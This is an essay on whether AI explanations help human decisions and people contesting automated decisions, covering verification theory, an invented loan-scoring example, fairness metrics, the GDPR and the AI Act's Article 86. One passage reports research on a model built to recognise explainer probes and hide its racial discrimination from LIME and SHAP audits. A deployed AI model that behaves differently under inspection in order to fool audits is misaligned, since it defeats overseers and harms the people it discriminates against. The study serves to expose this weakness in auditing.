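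Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They did not test this, but it may help explain why explanations add so little. For example, an explanation of how a model identified a bird as a sparrow helps only readers who already know enough about birds to recognise when that answer is wrong.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis by the same team, is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find, read and analyse experiments with generative AI, extracting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

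This does not contradict Haag's finding, because the comparison is with people who had no AI. If explanations persuade people to follow an AI that is better than they are, the gain over unaided people will grow even if nobody gets better at spotting errors. The result is also tentative, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they regard the differences as descriptive. They checked samples of only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

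### Verifying an answer instead of trusting the system

Fok and Weld, who both worked on the experiments with Bansal, propose a reason why explanations so rarely help. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the recommendation is correct.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI's answer is only that there is a way through, the user has to believe it or solve the maze. If the answer also includes a drawing of the route, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems, whose solutions may take very long to find but are quick to check.

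The benefit depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. Suppose someone has to solve 100 mazes, and solving a maze takes a minute while checking a route takes five seconds. If the AI draws a valid route in 70 mazes, the person can check all 100 routes and solve the other 30 mazes in about 38 minutes, instead of 100 minutes. The person makes no mistakes by relying on the AI, even though it is wrong 30% of the time. But if checking a route took 50 seconds, the same procedure would take about 113 minutes, and ignoring the AI would be quicker.

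Most explanations do not let the user check whether the model is right. A judge may learn that a model predicts reoffending mainly from a defendant's age and previous arrests, but she still cannot tell whether this defendant will reoffend. Similarly, highlighted words in a review show what influenced the model, but not whether it was right. A passage from a trusted source that answers a factual question does allow the check, because the user can read the answer there.

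Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 results from published experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow verification, and people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In five, which involved mazes, factual questions and multiple-choice questions, the explanations allowed verification and people with the AI outperformed both. In the remaining three, people with the AI outperformed both even though the explanations did not allow verification, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

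The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the results of the experiments were already published. They also say that verification is usually a matter of degree, but their table has only yes and no. This matters for the law-test questions, where they classed the explanations as not allowing verification, although one might expect people to be able to check a logical argument. People who read these explanations did worse when the AI was wrong, presumably because the arguments for wrong answers were convincing. If an explanation counts as allowing verification only when people catch the errors, the theory is nearly true by definition. Fok and Weld concede that it may appear self-evident, but reply that most research on explanation has pursued other aims.

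Verification may also work in only one direction. A valid route proves that a maze can be solved. If a suggested route crosses a wall, the user learns only that this route fails, and another may still work.

The theory also offers little help where people most want it. Nobody at a bail hearing can verify whether a defendant will reoffend, and Fok and Weld accept that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. Explanations might still teach a user where a system tends to go wrong. The book review experiment gives some support for this, because the highlighted words did not verify anything, yet people did better with them when the AI was wrong. Fok and Weld say an explanation can sometimes expose an obvious flaw in how an AI reached its answer, but they regard this as the best case.

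They also claim that the faithfulness of an explanation is "largely irrelevant" to whether it improves decisions. This is true of the maze, where one program could guess that there is a way through and another could draw the route, and the user could check the route as easily as if one program had done both. The more successful highlights at Carnegie Mellon also didn't describe the model's reasons. Aids like these give evidence about the answer, but the user learns little from them about the system or what it will do in other cases.

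Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model or predict whether it will work in new conditions. Checking answers one at a time may not reveal such problems, and it would not have exposed the asthma pattern.

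## Explanations for people affected by a decision

The participants in these experiments could accept or reject the AI's recommendation, but when a bank refuses someone a loan, it has already relied on its model. The applicant has to decide whether to challenge the result.

In a loan decision, DARPA's end user is the loan officer. He sees hundreds of outputs, so it helps him to know that the model is right nine times in ten. The applicant sees only her own and wants to know whether it is wrong. Nobody can check in advance whether she would repay the loan, but she knows her income and payment history better than the officer does, so she can check many of the facts behind the prediction if the bank tells her what they are.

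The bank and the applicant may also disagree about whether an explanation has worked. Suppose that ten of every 100 refusals are mistaken, and that a new explanatory letter cuts complaints from 20 to eight per 100 refusals. The bank might call this a success. But if complaints about mistaken refusals fall from six to two, the letter has discouraged four people from making complaints they should have won.

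### Two conditions for a useful explanation

In the 2017 version of his paper, Lipton called it an open question how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". He noted that the new European rules also wanted decisions to be contestable, meaning that people could challenge them. For an explanation to be useful in that setting, he thought, it must meet two conditions:

1. It presents clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions.
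2. It offers some natural way of contesting those propositions, and of changing the decision appropriately if they turn out to be false.

A proposition is falsifiable if some possible evidence would show it to be false. "You missed two payments" is falsifiable, because bank statements could refute it. "Your profile does not meet our criteria" gives the applicant nothing to refute. Lipton complained that little published work on interpretability dealt with contestability, but he did not develop the conditions himself.

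An invented loan refusal shows how demanding they are. A bank scores applicants by the rule

score = I − D − 4M − 3P

where I is income and D is debt, both in thousands of euros, M is the number of missed payments in the past two years, and P is 1 for people who live in a district with many defaults and 0 for everyone else. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 18. Its records show an applicant with an income of €33,000, debts of €6,000, two missed payments and an address in such a district. Her score is 33 − 6 − 8 − 3 = 16, so the bank refuses. However, one of the missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name. Her score should have been 20.

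Suppose first that the bank sends her a list of influential features, saying "The main factors were your payment history and your existing debts." The list is true, but she has no evidence about which features the model is sensitive to. It would be more useful if it gave the recorded values, since she knows how many payments she missed. Even then, she could not tell whether the mistake affected the decision. If her score had been 10, correcting the record would not have changed the decision.

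A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 as something companies could offer without revealing how their models work. The bank might write, "With €2,000 more income you would have been accepted." That is also true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But the applicant could accept it, look for a better-paid job and never learn about the missed payment. The bank could have chosen other counterfactuals that are equally true:

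| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| €2,000 more income | 18 |
| €2,000 less debt | 18 |
| One missed payment fewer | 20 |
| An address in another district | 19 |

Only the third would lead her to the mistake, because she would reply that she had missed only one payment. A counterfactual can therefore meet Lipton's first condition, depending on which one the bank picks. A developer who wants to give practical advice will probably offer changes that an applicant can make, and leave out features such as age or sex. This is sensible for someone planning her next application, but the features she cannot change may be the ones she most needs to know about if she is considering a challenge.

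With the full scoring rule and her recorded data, she can find the wrong entry and work out that her score should have been 20. This meets the first condition best, but only because the rule has four terms. A printout of a large neural network would not help her. Publishing the rule also makes it easier to manipulate, as in Lipton's example of borrowers who ask for higher credit limits. She would also need some assurance that the bank had used the rule it sent her.

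An explanation can't meet the second condition by itself, because the bank must then look at her evidence, correct the record, run the model again and act on the result. The explanation still affects how easily the bank can avoid doing so. If she has the rule, she knows that the corrected score is high enough. With only the list, she can't tell whether the bank has applied the rule properly if it corrects the record and refuses her again.

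The district penalty raises a problem that Lipton's conditions do not cover. The applicant does live in the district, so she has no false proposition to contest. She objects that her neighbours' defaults should not count against her. Lipton makes a similar objection in a footnote on courts' risk scores, where he thinks it reasonable to argue that punishing people for their predicted risk is usually unethical. A defendant could accept every factual statement in the explanation of a sentence based on such a score and still have good grounds to object. A challenge procedure therefore has to let people dispute the rule as well as the facts.

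### Explanation and justification

The most accurate explanation of this refusal is that the bank counted someone else's missed payment against the applicant. That explanation is complete, and it shows that the decision was wrong. A justification, in Miller's sense, would have to show that the decision was right, however the bank reached it, so even a refusal decided by a coin toss could be justified.

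Some researchers use "explanation" for what Miller calls justification. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI did so in a talk summarised in Stumpf, Teso and Daly's *Explainability in Focus* (2025), the report of a research seminar. He defines explanations as constructions that convey a well-founded argument for why a conclusion is valid, and says they do not necessarily reflect what the model did. In his group's work, a language model generates such an argument, and the same model is then queried to check that its answers confirm each fact and each inference. Clark calls the result faithful in the sense that it agrees with those answers, but it may still be a poor account of how the model reached its conclusion.

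An argument of this kind can meet Lipton's first condition, since it consists of statements that people can refute. It may not meet the second, because if the model's output was based on something else, refuting the argument gives no reason to expect a different output. The bank could keep generating new arguments for the same refusal.

One remedy is to require a true account of how the model reached its output. Another is to hold the bank to the reasons it gives, so that the refusal is invalid if those reasons are unsound, whatever actually caused it. The second remedy works even for a model that nobody understands, but it would not uncover discrimination hidden behind respectable reasons, as in Lipton's example of college admissions. An applicant whose debts really are too high for a loan could get a sound justification and never learn that the model had also lowered her score because of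 her surname.

### Can explanations show that a system is fair?

Lipton observed that people who demand fairness often end up demanding interpretable models, because a good score for accuracy or AUC gives little assurance that a model's decisions are acceptable. Explanations may not provide that assurance either. If a bank refuses 20% of the women who would have repaid a loan but only 10% of the men who would have, each woman's refusal letter might still correctly give her debts as the reason, and the disparity would appear only when somebody compared the two groups.

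Explanations can also hide discrimination, as Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME makes altered copies of a person's record, many of which look unlike any real record. The researchers trained a program to recognise these copies, then built a model of reoffending that used only race to classify real defendants but switched to an irrelevant feature when it received an altered copy. LIME's explanations therefore pointed to the irrelevant feature. SHAP could also be fooled, but less easily.

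The experiment by Slack and colleagues shows that a regulator could not rely on LIME to catch a dishonest developer. Comparing the model's outputs for black and white defendants would have exposed the discrimination at once, since race alone determined how the model classified real people. The experiment does not show how often explanations of ordinary models miss discrimination, because Slack and colleagues built their models to deceive.

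Testing outcomes has a difficulty of its own, which is that people have to decide which outcomes should be equal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whose 2016 paper Lipton cites, used the following relation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a group who will reoffend, v is the share of those labelled high-risk who do reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The false positive rate is the share of people who will not reoffend but get the high-risk label anyway. In an invented example, the tool has the same v and the same m for two groups of 1,000 people:

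| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk label is right (v) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Reoffenders missed (m) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get one. When p differs between groups, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all three measures. Neither an explanation of the tool nor more data would settle which measure matters most.

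Comparing groups also requires knowing who belongs to each, and the law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act, lets developers and users of any AI system process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment does not require them to check for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

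Comparing outcomes is therefore the better way to find out whether a system treats groups differently. Explanations are more useful afterwards, for finding the cause, which in the bank's case might be the district penalty. But a regulator or the bank has to run the comparison. The applicant has one refusal letter, so an explanation may be the only evidence she can get.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

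Three passages of the General Data Protection Regulation bear on her case. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Where a company may make such a decision to enter into a contract, the person has the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the regulation but which creates no duties by itself.

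In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a "right to explanation", and Lipton cited them for the phrase. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the regulation contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. They pointed out that the binding articles did not mention one, and thought the regulation entitled people only to more general information about how a system works.

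The question reached the EU's highest court through a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, and Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling.

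CK challenged the city in another court, which asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. Together, these came close to the full scoring rule. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answers.

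In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. The court based the right on Article 15 and used the recital to interpret it. It held that the right's main purpose is to let people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. Goodman and Flaxman have turned out to be closer to the law on this point than their critics, although the critics had read the text accurately.

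The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They ruled that a company cannot meet its duty by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They suggested it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The ruling would serve the applicant in the invented example better than the income counterfactual alone. The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a merely plausible justification would not be enough. She must also be able to understand which of her data the bank used, so the bank could not leave out her district. A separate right of access lets her check that the data are correct, which is how she would find the missed payment. Together these duties would meet much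 of Lipton's first condition.

They also partly answer his question about proof. A company can no longer refuse simply by citing trade secrets, but has to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. CK may never be able to verify the explanation herself, but a judge could. This helps only people who are prepared to go to court, and CK got this ruling more than five years after her first victory.

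The GDPR meets Lipton's second condition less fully than the first. Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision, and other articles let them correct their data, sue or claim compensation. But Article 22 does not specify when a company must reverse its decision. The bank would have to remove the other customer's missed payment from its records, and a member of staff would have to consider the applicant's case, but the article does not oblige the bank to approve her, even if her corrected score is high enough.

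The right also depends on the decision being fully automated, so a company could seemingly avoid it by having an employee approve each output. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the judgment, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone.

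### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) also covers decisions that people base on an AI system's output. It applies to most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope notes. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

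This right is broader than the data protection right but requires less. A bank might argue that it had described the system's role by writing that a loan officer consulted a credit score, and the main elements of the decision by naming payment history and debt. That would be little better than the list of influential features. A court might require more, as the Court of Justice did when it interpreted the equally vague phrase "meaningful information". The right itself includes no way to contest the decision, so it does not meet Lipton's second condition.

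It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left both the article and its date unchanged. But the Omnibus postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. One could argue that the right already exists because Annex III lists the systems, or that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

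Another provision supports the second reading. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Every credit model a bank uses today is in this group. Read literally, the provision would mean that an applicant has no claim under Article 86 now, and would still have none in 2028 if the bank kept its old model. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply.

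The Omnibus also postponed a duty in Article 26 to tell people when someone uses a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Even if Article 86 already applies, an applicant refused by a loan officer may not know there was an AI system to ask about.
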